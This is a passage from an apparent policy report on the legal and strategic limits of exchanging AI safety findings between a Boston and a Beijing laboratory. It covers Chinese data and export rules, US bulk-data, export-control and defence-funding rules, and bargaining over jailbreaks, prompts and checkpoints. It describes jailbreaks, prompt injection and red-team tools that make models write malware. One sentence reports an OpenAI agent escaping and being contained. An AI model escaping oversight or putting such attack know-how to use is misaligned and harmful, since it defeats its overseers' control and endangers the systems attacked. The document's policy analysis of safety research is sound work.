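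One-sided benefit is harder to fix. In the fourth row of the table, Boston loses a point every month, and the promise of a long relationship doesn't make up for that, so Boston needs a larger return. Suppose Beijing also shares the Chinese model's checkpoints, which are worth 3 points to Boston and reduce Beijing's gain by 1 point. Each laboratory then gains 2 points a month.

The exchange also shouldn't have a fixed end date. If both laboratories know that June is the last month, neither has a reason to send anything in June. Neither then loses anything by cheating in May, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Even without an end date, the example shows only that sharing can last, because neither laboratory will start if each expects the other to send nothing.

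The example leaves out that a safer Chinese model may protect Americans too, as Soviet nuclear locks did. If a repair in Beijing were worth 3 points to Boston, Boston would gain by sending the finding even if it received nothing in return. It could not credibly threaten to stop, because it would hurt itself by stopping. Conditions therefore work best for findings that mainly benefit the recipient, and make much less sense for warnings about a danger to both countries.

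### Who argues for conditions in AI

Few people argue for restricting the exchange of AI safety findings or making it conditional. The clearest proposal for conditional exchange in AI concerns technology more broadly. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies a bargain in which the leading country shares some of its discoveries and the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology, while the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits most of them not to build nuclear weapons.

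In their model, sharing discoveries can work where payment would fail. A leader that pays a rival not to race may stop paying once it is too far ahead for the rival to catch up. Shared discoveries keep the rival close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its promise. The bargain doesn't require either side to monitor the other perfectly. But if the winner stands to gain a lot, the bargain works only when the gap between the countries is neither too large nor too small. The United States would also have to give China the kind of technical knowledge that RAND wants to protect, in return for restraint that might be hard to check.

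*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines a more extreme case, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings at once. In that model, laboratories slow to the pace they would have chosen together, because none can get ahead. RAND fears that sharing will help a rival catch up, whereas Gan's result depends on all the laboratories staying level. It also depends on all of them publishing, since a laboratory that kept its findings secret while the others published could get ahead.

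Other proposals include benefits for both sides but don't make sharing depend on them. Li's China Focus essay suggests that American and Chinese researchers jointly help countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America govern AI. This work would give the United States and China a stake in keeping their research ties, but the direct benefits would go to the countries they help. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, as a condition for useful talks rather than in exchange for findings. She also asks for safe places to meet, because researchers worry that taking part could make later travel or academic exchanges harder.

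Thorbecke thinks governments shouldn't bargain over safety at all, for example by trading tariff truces or access to chips for promises about shared risks. This makes sense for urgent warnings, since a government that withheld one to get a better deal would endanger its own citizens too. It makes less sense for checkpoints or a large evaluation dataset, which the owner may have no reason to share without getting something in return.

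### How jailbreaks differ from seeds and virus samples

The main precedents for conditional exchange are the benefit-sharing arrangements in biology. A country can bargain with a sample of a new virus if nobody else has one. A jailbreak gives a country less leverage, because testers elsewhere may find it independently. The jailbreak that led the US government to restrict Fable 5, for example, was simple enough that many people could have tried it. This weakens the case for conditions. It also weakens the case for restriction, because withholding a jailbreak may not protect a country for long.

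Other AI safety material is harder to replace. The Beijing laboratory's test prompts come from users in China, and researchers in Boston can't easily collect the same conversations. Only a model's developer has its training checkpoints, unless the developer shares them. Conditions on exchange are therefore more plausible for evaluation datasets and model internals than for jailbreaks.

A jailbreak may also stop working when the developer next updates the model, whereas a seed in a well-kept collection can be useful decades later and a virus sample can remain valuable for research even after the virus has changed. If lawyers negotiated terms for each jailbreak, it might be useless by the time they finished. Laboratories would therefore need to agree in advance on what each will send, how quickly, and what happens if a reviewer objects.

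The third difference is what the recipient may do with the material. A country that supplies seeds may complain that foreign companies profit from them, and a share of the profits would at least answer that complaint. Money can't do much for a government that thinks it is losing a military lead. Biology has a version of this problem too, because research on dangerous viruses can help someone make a weapon. But the two leading AI powers see each other as rivals across the whole field. A biological agreement is therefore a poor guide for safety methods that also make models more capable, because even a generous return may not persuade either power to share them.

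### Where the views part

The three views are to cooperate within the existing rules, to restrict exchange further, and to make it conditional. Much of the disagreement between them comes down to four questions:

1. What do the rules forbid? People who would work within them need the permitted material to include something worth sharing. A conditional exchange also requires both governments to permit the return. If American controls prevent the Boston laboratory from sending checkpoints, it can't offer them in exchange for Chinese ones. Those who favor restriction worry that the rules still let too much through.

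2. What does review do to findings? A short review that removes dangerous details could reassure those who favor restriction without ending the exchange. A long one could make a jailbreak worthless, and an unexplained refusal could make an honest partner look like a cheat.

3. Do the partners deliver what they promise? Conditional exchange depends on this most, while a country may share a nuclear lock or an urgent warning even if it gets nothing back. Promises can also be too vague to check. In mid-November 2026, public statements about the planned US-China channel for AI incidents did not say who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

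4. Does the data have to move at all? If Boston can send its code to Beijing and receive only test results, Beijing keeps its users' chats and has less reason to fear cherry-picking. Remote analysis won't satisfy everyone who favors restriction, because the code may reveal a testing method and the results may expose a weakness.

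## What Chinese law lets researchers send abroad

Different Chinese rules cover different parts of what the Beijing laboratory has promised to send to Boston. Data laws govern the prompts from users' chats, technology export controls govern the model internals, and rules on software flaws may govern the unpublished jailbreaks. Different authorities enforce each set of rules, so permission from one doesn't count as permission from another.

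### Three routes for personal data

The Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, sorts data by how much harm its misuse could do. Important data gets strict protection, and core data, a smaller category that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy and other major public interests, gets even stricter protection. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, covers information about identifiable people. The chats fall under the second law and could also fall under the first.

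An organisation that wants to send personal information abroad normally has to use one of three routes:

1. A security assessment, in which the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, examines the transfer beforehand and may refuse it.
2. A standard contract, which the regulator wrote and the exporter and the foreign recipient sign. The exporter files it with the regulator's provincial office within ten working days of its taking effect.
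3. Certification, in which an accredited body checks how the exporter and recipient handle the data.

In March 2024 the regulator relaxed these requirements in its Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows. Which route an organisation must use now depends mainly on how many people's data it has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year. Operators of critical infrastructure face stricter rules.

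| Personal information sent abroad this year | Route |
|---|---|
| Not sensitive, fewer than 100,000 people | None needed |
| Not sensitive, 100,000 to just under 1 million people | Standard contract or certification |
| Not sensitive, 1 million people or more | Security assessment |
| Sensitive, fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive, 10,000 people or more | Security assessment |

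Sensitive information includes a person's health, religious beliefs, bank accounts and movements, and anything about a child under 14. If the prompts contain sensitive information about each of the 12,000 users, the laboratory exceeds the threshold of 10,000 people and needs a security assessment. A user who asks even one question about a rash counts toward that threshold.

Only some of the chats are about health, though. If 4,000 users revealed something sensitive, a standard contract would be enough. But the laboratory would have to check the chats to know the number, because people mention their debts, churches and children while asking for help with something else. A cautious university would probably treat the whole collection as sensitive unless somebody had checked it.

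The university, not the laboratory, is probably the legal exporter, so if its medical department sent 5,000 patients' records abroad in March, that would use up half the allowance. The laboratory also can't avoid the limit by splitting the prompts between two contracts, because the regulator's 2023 measures on the standard contract forbid splitting a transfer to avoid an assessment.

### What an assessment involves

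The laboratory would first write its own assessment of the risks and agree legal terms with the recipient in Boston. The regulator's provincial office then has five working days to check that the application is complete, and the national regulator has seven to decide whether to accept it. The regulator's assessment should take no more than 45 working days, but the regulator can extend that. Without an extension, the whole process takes nearly three months. Officials consider the purpose of the transfer, the sensitivity of the data, the law in the recipient's country and the recipient's ability to protect the data.

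An approval lasts three years and can cover repeated transfers if the purpose, the kind of data and the recipient stay the same, so most of the delay comes at the start. That delay is tolerable for an evaluation dataset, which should still be useful three months later, but it would be much worse for jailbreaks.

Consent may be harder to get than approval. The exporter must tell users which foreign recipient will get their data and why, and if it relies on consent, it must get separate consent for the export. A box that users ticked when they opened a chatbot account would not normally be enough, so exporting old chats might require contacting 12,000 people. If the chats came from a chatbot company, that company also needed a legal basis for giving them to the university.

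### What Article 3 exempts

Under Article 3 of the 2024 provisions, data from academic cooperation is exempt from all three routes if it contains no personal information or important data. As far as the data rules are concerned, this exemption would cover prompts that the researchers wrote themselves, benchmark scores and most testing software.

Real prompts would qualify only if the laboratory had anonymised them, which in Chinese law means that nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Removing names is not enough, because a question about a rare disease from a 43-year-old bus driver in a named small town may identify him to anyone who lives there. The laboratory could rewrite such prompts until they identified nobody, but they might then look more like test questions, which using real chats was meant to avoid.

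A less drastic option is to remove only the sensitive information. The laboratory would then be exporting ordinary personal information about 12,000 people, far below the threshold of 100,000, so it would need none of the three routes. It would still have to inform users and obtain any necessary consent. The two laboratories could use real prompts on most subjects and invented ones on health.

Under the regulator's guidance, a file stored on a server in Beijing counts as exported if researchers in Boston can log in and read it, so these rules still apply.

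### Important data in practice

Important data needs a security assessment before export, however small the file. For several years the main difficulty was knowing which data counted as important, because the law defines it by the harm a leak could do, and exporters could seldom be sure that their data was harmless.

The 2024 provisions made it easier to send data abroad. Organisations must still identify and declare important data under the relevant rules, but they need not apply for an assessment on that ground unless an authority has told them that their data is important or has published a description that covers it. Regulations that took effect in January 2025 repeat this protection. Free trade zones can also publish lists of the data that still needs a procedure, and data not on the list can leave without one. Beijing's 2024 list covered five industries, including AI, but a zone's list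 helps only organisations that come under the zone's rules.

The regulator does approve some exports of important data. It said in 2025 that by March of that year it had assessed 44 applications to export such data and rejected seven. The applications covered 509 kinds of data, and the regulator allowed 325 of them (64 per cent) to be exported. But 44 applications in two and a half years is few for a country of China's size, and many organisations may have decided not to apply.

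Ordinary chats about homework or headaches are unlikely to be important data, but red-team findings could be. China's national standard on classifying data highlights information that someone could use to attack critical infrastructure, and a record of how a model broke into a Chinese electricity company's software would fit that description. Illegally exporting important data can bring a fine of up to 10 million yuan in serious cases.

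The Data Security Law also forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without official approval. If one of the shared jailbreaks were used in an attack on an American company, the Beijing laboratory would need that approval before sending its logs to the FBI to clear its name.

### The rules on undisclosed flaws

In July 2021 China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued rules on security vulnerabilities in "network products", which include hardware and software. The rules took effect that September and set different duties for companies that make a product and people who find flaws in it.

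A product's maker must report a vulnerability to the industry ministry within two days of learning of it, and must also see that it gets repaired. The rules encourage independent finders to report vulnerabilities but set them no such deadline. Finders generally may not publish a vulnerability before the maker has offered a repair, unless they have assessed the need for publishing early with the maker and reported to the authorities. They also may not supply tools designed specifically to exploit vulnerabilities, or give information about an undisclosed vulnerability to any foreign organisation or person except the product's maker.

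If jailbreaks count as vulnerabilities, that last restriction would stop the Beijing laboratory from sending its list to Boston. The laboratory could still report a flaw in an American model to its American developer, which could then tell Boston. No similar route exists for a flaw in a Chinese model.

The best-known case under the rules involved Log4j, a free program that records what other software does and is used in a huge number of systems. On 24 November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reported a severe flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j. The industry ministry learned of the flaw from others on 9 December and then suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about threats. The company said it had not at first realised how serious the flaw was.

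Apache made the software, so the rules allowed Alibaba Cloud to tell it about the flaw. Alibaba Cloud's reported offence was failing to tell the ministry promptly. A Chinese researcher could still conclude that warning foreigners is risky unless the ministry is told at the same time or earlier.

American researchers have a different worry, that flaws they report to a Chinese company could reach Chinese intelligence. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how vulnerability reports pass from the industry ministry to other bodies, including ones connected with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. The reporting deadline applies to a product's maker however it learned of the flaw, so if researchers in Boston warned Moonshot about a vulnerability in Kimi K3, Moonshot would have two days to pass the details to the industry ministry.

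### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

The 2021 rules don't define a vulnerability, and they predate ChatGPT. A conventional flaw sits in particular lines of code that the maker can correct, but a jailbreak exploits something the model learned in training, so there may be no line to correct. The same wording may also work on models from five companies, in which case it is unclear who the maker is.

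A Chinese national standard from 2020 describes a vulnerability broadly, as an exploitable weakness that arises in a product's design, production or operation. A jailbreak easily fits that description. Chinese officials have also begun to use "vulnerability" this way. In September 2025 the national internet emergency response centre announced that a public test of Chinese AI products had found 281 vulnerabilities, 177 of them specific to large models. The problems included prompt injection and improper output.

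Although the announcement of a test isn't a legal ruling, the rules very probably cover prompt injection that makes an AI agent hand over a user's files, because it is hard to distinguish from an ordinary security flaw. They are less likely to cover a prompt that gets a chatbot to praise a banned book. The most valuable entries in the laboratory's list, which get a model to help with a cyberattack, fall somewhere in between. A university lawyer who approved the list would take a real risk for little benefit, so it is sensible to assume that the list can't be sent to Boston.

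Waiting for a repair may not help much with an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. While old copies remain in use, it isn't clear when someone who finds a flaw may treat it as repaired and publish it.

### The October 2026 announcement

China controls technology exports through a two-part catalogue. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the July 2025 version, one part lists technologies that nobody may export, and the other, much longer part lists technologies whose export is restricted. Earlier versions covered some AI. In 2020, during the dispute over the sale of TikTok, the government added technology for personalised recommendations and for voice and other AI interfaces.

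On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry published Announcement No. 48, which proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and invited comments until 15 November. From the day of publication, it also required exporters to register before exporting any of the 40. Until the ministries adopt a revised catalogue and it takes effect, registration is compulsory but the proposed bans and licensing requirements do not apply.

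An exporter has to register in four situations:

- It transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
- It licenses technology from China for use abroad.
- The technology's owner, or whoever controls the owner, becomes foreign.
- The ministry expressly demands registration.

The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on 16 October. On the form, exporters state who is sending and receiving the technology, where it is going, what it is for and how much money they expect. The commerce ministry explained in its answers to reporters (2026) that exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

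These questions suit a commercial sale better than a research project. *No Escape, China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, connects the new controls with Manus, which developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, the Chinese government ordered the parties to cancel the sale. But the wording of the controls isn't limited to sales. If the Chinese developer let Boston use its unpublished checkpoints, even for free, it would probably be licensing technology for use abroad and would have to register.

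Yuyuan Tantian's *What Is the "Chinese AI Ban" About?* (2026) reported on 23 October, a week after the announcement, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered without trouble and had since released technology openly and licensed it abroad. Yuyuan Tantian is a state-linked account and was defending the policy. Both companies are also prominent, and a university sending checkpoints to an American laboratory might have a different experience. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that they were waiting for clearer operating guidance.

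### Which models the draft would restrict

The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests, according to Rong:

1. Its training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps).
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. Its ability ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first two tests cover different models. A common estimate of training compute is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 50 billion for each token and trains on 30 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 operations to train. This is less than a tenth of the first limit, but the model would still meet the second test.

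The ranking test is the least predictable, because a model can enter or leave the top ten when someone else releases a new one. Rong gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, as an example of a model that only the ranking test would cover. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion.

A model's training data can also bring it under the draft. A model that provides a service after training on core data would go on the prohibited list, and one trained on important data would be restricted. Yuyuan Tantian points out that the model's size makes no difference. A small hospital model could therefore face stricter treatment than Kimi K3, and a foreign partner might be unable to find out why.

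### What the exemptions are worth to researchers

Neither the draft nor the registration duty covers technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through open-source release or academic papers. Researchers in Boston can therefore use the published weights of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Rong concludes that ERNIE 5.0 doesn't qualify for this exemption because it is closed. Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that models that are already open fall outside the controls, while future open models would get an automatic licence. The ministry says automatic licensing is almost the same as exporting as soon as one has filed.

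Unpublished checkpoints are harder to classify. They have never been public, so the release of the finished weights doesn't clearly exempt them. A checkpoint normally has as many parameters as the finished model, even one from the first week of training that can barely form a sentence. Read literally, the 2-trillion-parameter test would cover a Kimi K3 checkpoint with no commercial or military value.

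The laboratory might still get an automatic licence, which the ministry offers for joint research and development that uses resources abroad. A project that uses Boston's computers and an American model seems to fit, but the ministry's answers don't define the phrase. If it doesn't qualify, the laboratory or the developer would need an ordinary licence. Under China's general regulations on technology trade, the authorities have 30 working days to review an application. The applicant may not begin substantive negotiations with the foreign party until they approve it, although research partners usually work out what they want from each other by talking first. Once the contract is signed, the authorities have another 15 working days to examine it.

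Releasing a checkpoint publicly could be easier than sending it to one laboratory, because an open release would qualify for an automatic licence without any argument about what counts as joint research. But it would also make the checkpoint available to everyone the developer might have wanted to keep it from.

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology leaves China, and it says the controls on large models do not cover access through an application programming interface (a connection that lets one program query another), an app or a website. Researchers in Boston could therefore send test questions to a restricted closed model in China and keep the answers. Transferring a copy of that model to run on their own machines would be a controlled export. It is less certain whether the controls would cover an interface that returned recordings of the model's internal activity, because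 the ministry's examples concern ordinary use.

The data rules also matter for recordings made while a model processes real users' prompts, because researchers can sometimes recover the prompts from the recordings. The university should therefore handle these recordings as carefully as the prompts themselves. Researchers can avoid this problem by using made-up prompts.

### AI tools for attack and defence

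The draft would also prohibit the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict the export of technology that uses AI to help find vulnerabilities. The ministry worries, as many safety researchers do, that somebody could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence or government systems, and that the tools might reach hostile groups.

A jailbreak is only an input, so it isn't obviously a prohibited or restricted technology, but the program a red team builds to find jailbreaks could be. If the program makes a model write malware, change it to escape detection and try again, it comes close to the prohibited entry, even when the team only wants to measure the danger. A test of whether a model can discover flaws in a browser comes close to the restricted entry.

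Sophisticated test software could also fall under the draft's restrictions on AI agents. Rong reports that the draft would restrict planning technology that breaks a job into 20 or more steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90 per cent success rate on those steps. It would also restrict systems that coordinate 60 or more agents at once, or choose reliably among 200 or more outside tools, if they met further performance conditions.

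PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) notes that the draft appeared while China and the United States were making progress in AI safety talks. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) links it to China's rivalry with the United States, though the ministry says the draft targets no country. The AI cases that the ministry lists for fast-tracking include neither safety research nor urgent warnings. For biomedicine, the ministry promises automatic licences to export restricted technology needed in a public health emergency. Adding a similar promise for AI emergencies would be a small change.

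### A verdict on each item

The prompts are the easiest of the three to make comply with the law, and the jailbreaks are the hardest. In the table, "free" means that the exporter needs no filing or approval under the rules described here, though it may still need users' consent, the developer's agreement or its university's permission to publish.

| What the Beijing laboratory wants to send | Verdict |
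|---|---|
| Made-up prompts, or fully anonymised ones | Free |
| Real prompts from 12,000 users, with everything sensitive removed | Free |
| Real prompts with sensitive details of fewer than 10,000 people | Free after filing a standard contract, or with certification |
| Real prompts with sensitive details of all 12,000 people | Licensed, through a security assessment |
| Jailbreaks that are already public | Free |
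| Undisclosed jailbreaks, sent to the developer of the affected model | Free |
| Undisclosed jailbreaks, sent to Boston | Forbidden if they count as vulnerabilities, which is the safer assumption |
| Published weights | Free |
| Ordinary online access to a closed model | Free |
| Unpublished checkpoints of a model that meets one of the three tests | Free after registration under the interim rule; licensed, perhaps automatically, once the draft takes effect |
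| Checkpoints of a model trained on core data | Forbidden once the draft takes effect |
| Recordings of a published model's activity on made-up prompts | Probably free |

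## What American and European law lets researchers send abroad

Three American departments affect what the Boston laboratory may send to Beijing. The Justice Department restricts transfers of Americans' personal data, the Commerce Department controls technology, and the Defense Department limits funding for universities that work with certain Chinese institutions. Much depends on the recipient and on whether anyone pays. The laboratory may need a licence to send a file to one Beijing university but not to send the same file to another.

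### The bulk data rule

Since April 2025 the Justice Department has restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to "countries of concern". CU Anschutz's *Bulk Sensitive Data Access Rule*, a guide for researchers at a Colorado medical campus, lists six: China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and Cuba. The department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) explains that foreign governments could use such data for blackmail or espionage, or to intimidate journalists and dissidents.

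The rule applies mainly to "bulk" data, and the threshold depends on the type.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as the proteins in a person's cells | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as face scans and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health | 10,000 people |
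| Finances | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a Social Security number | 100,000 people |

The count includes only transfers between the same two parties in the previous 12 months. Records sent by Boston's medical school to a hospital in Shanghai would not count towards the laboratory's limit for Beijing, whereas in China all of a university's exports count towards one total.

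If 4,000 of the 12,000 American users revealed something about their health, the prompts would fall below the threshold. But a file that mixes several types of data is subject to the lowest of their thresholds. If the chat logs also recorded the precise location of users' devices, the threshold would drop to 1,000, and the same 4,000 people would exceed it. The laboratory should therefore delete the locations before sending the logs.

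The rule applies to bulk data even if the sender has anonymised or encrypted it. The Department of Justice rejected an exemption for users' consent, reasoning that individual decisions to share data add up to a security risk. It also set no minimum amount for data that someone markets as belonging to government employees, so a seller who advertised "chats from soldiers" could come under the rule with a very small file.

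### Paid and unpaid exchange

A large transfer can break the rule only if it is part of a sale, a licence to use the data or a similar commercial deal, or an employment, investment or vendor agreement. All of these involve payment or something else of value. The department bans sales outright but allows most of the other agreements if the American party meets its security requirements.

The Department of Justice gives two examples that help the Boston laboratory. In the first, an American researcher and a researcher in a country of concern exchange large amounts of biological data for several months while writing a journal article. The rule doesn't apply because neither pays the other, and the prospect of writing a paper together does not normally count as payment. The second example is a prohibited sale, in which a university in a country of concern gives an American researcher a grant that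 requires the researcher to hand over the data.

Boston could therefore send even the health-related chats of all 12,000 users, as long as the exchange was unpaid. Some universities are more cautious. The University of Illinois Chicago's *U.S. Department of Justice Data Security Program* tells staff that the rule has no educational exemption and that researchers living in countries of concern would not be able to access the data. It lists civil fines of up to $368,136 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. The Justice Department's own example supports the more permissive reading, but a university lawyer has little reason to risk relying on it. The laboratory can ask the department for a written opinion on a real project with named partners, and the department tries to issue one within 30 days.

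An explicit trade would be riskier. The researchers in the first example exchanged data from both countries, and the department did not treat the swap as payment. But if the Boston laboratory would send its prompts only in return for checkpoints that a company would pay for, the department might regard the Beijing laboratory's checkpoints as valuable consideration, which would make the exchange a prohibited sale. Spelling out what each side owes makes a conditional exchange look more commercial. The laboratories could avoid this problem by keeping large collections of health chats out of the bargain.

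The rule doesn't restrict researchers in Boston from receiving Chinese users' chats. It also doesn't treat a Chinese student living in Boston as a foreign person, but inviting a buyer over from China to collect the data would be evasion.

Keeping the chats on a server in Boston would not avoid the rule either, because the Department of Justice regards access by a country of concern as equivalent to export. For that reason, it refused a request during the consultation to distinguish between exporting data and analysing it in a secure environment. The department also applies the rule to some AI models. In one of its examples, an American subsidiary of a company in a country of concern sells access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data in its training set. The sale is illegal if the subsidiary knows, or should know, that customers could extract the data.

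### The exemption for federal grants

The rule exempts work under a federal grant or contract, even if it involves payment. The University of Rochester points out that the grant must direct or authorise the transfer. A hospital with a federal grant for genomic research could pay a Chinese laboratory to do part of that research. If the grant paid only for equipment, the exemption would not cover sharing the data.

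COGR, an association of American research universities, objected that the draft rule had no general exemption for research without federal funding. The final rule didn't add one, although it doesn't cover unpaid collaboration. This omission matters because private foundations pay for much of the joint work between the two countries. If an American foundation gave Boston money on condition that it share the chats with Beijing, the case would fall between the department's two examples.

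Agencies may also set their own stricter terms. The National Institutes of Health bars institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access databases even when the Justice Department would exempt the transfer, according to the University of Washington's *Exempt Data Transactions*.

### What export controls leave free

The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology. Technology includes the know-how for developing, making or using something. The main exclusions for researchers are for published information and fundamental research.

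Unclassified information counts as published once anyone can obtain it, for example from an open website, and pass it on without restriction. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also treats a manuscript, dataset or algorithm as published when a researcher sends it to a foreign co-author and intends to make it public if a journal accepts it. A researcher in Boston can therefore email an evaluation dataset to a co-author in Beijing before publication if the dataset will appear with the paper.

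Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results people ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* excludes the results from export regulations as long as the researchers intend to publish them.

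Safety researchers often don't intend to publish everything. The two laboratories, for example, are keeping their list of jailbreaks private. If their paper leaves out the prompts, the exclusion covers only the method and success rate it reports. Withholding a dangerous finding, even responsibly, can therefore bring it under export control.

The research exclusion also covers only a project's results. If an American company lends the Boston team its checkpoints, the checkpoints stay under the regulations even if the team publishes everything it learns from them. The team's recordings of the model's internal activity are results, so they could be exempt if the company lets the team publish them.

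A company can check a draft for confidential information it supplied, or briefly delay publication to protect a patent, without affecting the exclusion. But if the researchers give the company a general right to block publication of their findings, they lose the exclusion until that restriction ends.

Even without an exclusion, researchers in Boston may not need a licence. Most everyday technology is not on the Commerce Department's control list, and Americans can usually send it to a civilian recipient in China. A prompt that gets a chatbot to write a phishing email probably falls in this group. Since 2022, however, the list has included technology for developing "intrusion software", which gets past a computer's defences to steal data or run an attacker's commands. A red-team transcript in which a model writes a working exploit could come under that control. The control doesn't apply to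 reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, much like the Chinese exception for reporting a vulnerability to the product's maker.

### Deemed exports and the Entity List

If an American laboratory shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents are exempt. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston therefore usually counts as a foreigner under the export rules, even though the same student counts as an American under the bulk data rule.

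The student can normally work on AI without a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* confirm that fundamental research doesn't need one. But if borrowed checkpoints are subject to a licence requirement, the laboratory must get a licence for the student or deny the student access to them.

The Entity List names foreign organisations that the Commerce Department considers a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters generally need a licence to send them anything subject to the regulations, including everyday technology. The list includes Chinese universities with military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. In January 2025 the department added the AI company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, whose open model reportedly later helped contain an escaped OpenAI agent. In March 2025 it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial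 Intelligence, which had helped host an international meeting on AI safety a year earlier.

Researchers in Boston can still write a paper with an institution on the US Entity List, because the exclusions for published information and fundamental research still apply. But they might need a licence to warn Z.ai privately about a jailbreak that works on its model, even though they could post the same jailbreak online, where attackers could read it, without one. An exemption for safety warnings would fix this.

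A partner may also face restrictions because of its owners. In September 2025 the department extended the list to companies in which listed organisations own at least half. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) then suspended that change until 9 November 2026, with the possibility of an extension. The change hardly affects a public university, but Boston would need to check whether it is in force before working with a company's laboratory.

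### Whether the control on model weights still stands

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in China's 2026 draft. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule left out open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones. American companies could send controlled weights to many countries under an exception, but not to countries under an arms embargo, such as China.

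This rule has not been rescinded, though people often describe it as withdrawn. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. It sent a final rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later, as Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reported. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the 2025 rule remained legally in effect (GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)).

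Law firms had read the situation differently. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* judged that the weights control had "effectively been removed". Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted only that officials had not specifically addressed the control. After the auditors' decision, Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the rule, because the government has five years to bring a case. That is the safer approach, since a later administration could enforce the rule against exports that this one ignored.

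The department can also restrict a single model by letter, as it did with Fable 5 in June 2026. An American company deciding whether to give its checkpoints to a team with Chinese members must therefore consider the unenforced rule and the possibility that it could receive such a letter at any time. It also has trade secrets to protect, so it will probably refuse.

Early checkpoints may be easier to share under American law, because its limit depends on how much computation the training took, and a checkpoint from the first weeks could fall below it. China's limit depends on the number of parameters, so it treats early and final checkpoints the same.

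### Defence money and listed institutions

The Defense Department keeps a separate list of foreign universities and research institutes it considers security risks, under section 1286 of the 2019 defence act. AAU's *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026), a summary by an association of leading research universities, describes how Congress has since tied defence funding to the list. The 2025 act prohibits defence funding for universities that collaborate on fundamental research with a listed institution. The 2026 act extends the limits on collaboration and keeps a ban on funding where a researcher receives support from a listed institution.

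These laws could make a lawful exchange very expensive, though they don't prohibit Boston from sending anything. They also apply to fundamental research, the kind of open work the export rules don't cover. A university that depends on defence money would have good reason to avoid a listed partner, even on a small project the department wasn't funding.

In January 2026 the department also prohibited collaboration, in research it funds, with companies on a separate list of Chinese military companies. Tencent, which develops large AI models, has been on that list since January 2025. If the Beijing laboratory got its chats or checkpoints from a listed company, the Boston researchers would need to ask whether that company counted as a collaborator.

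### A benchmark that cannot leave

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 began pre-release model review in the United States. An earlier draft had more compulsory elements and gave the government up to 90 days with a model before release, according to CPO Magazine's *New US National Security Order Calls for Pre-Release Access and Assessment*. After technology leaders lobbied against that draft, President Trump signed a voluntary version, which limits review to 30 days. Even 30 days is a long time for the companies, since R&D World (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's major releases at 49 days in 2026.

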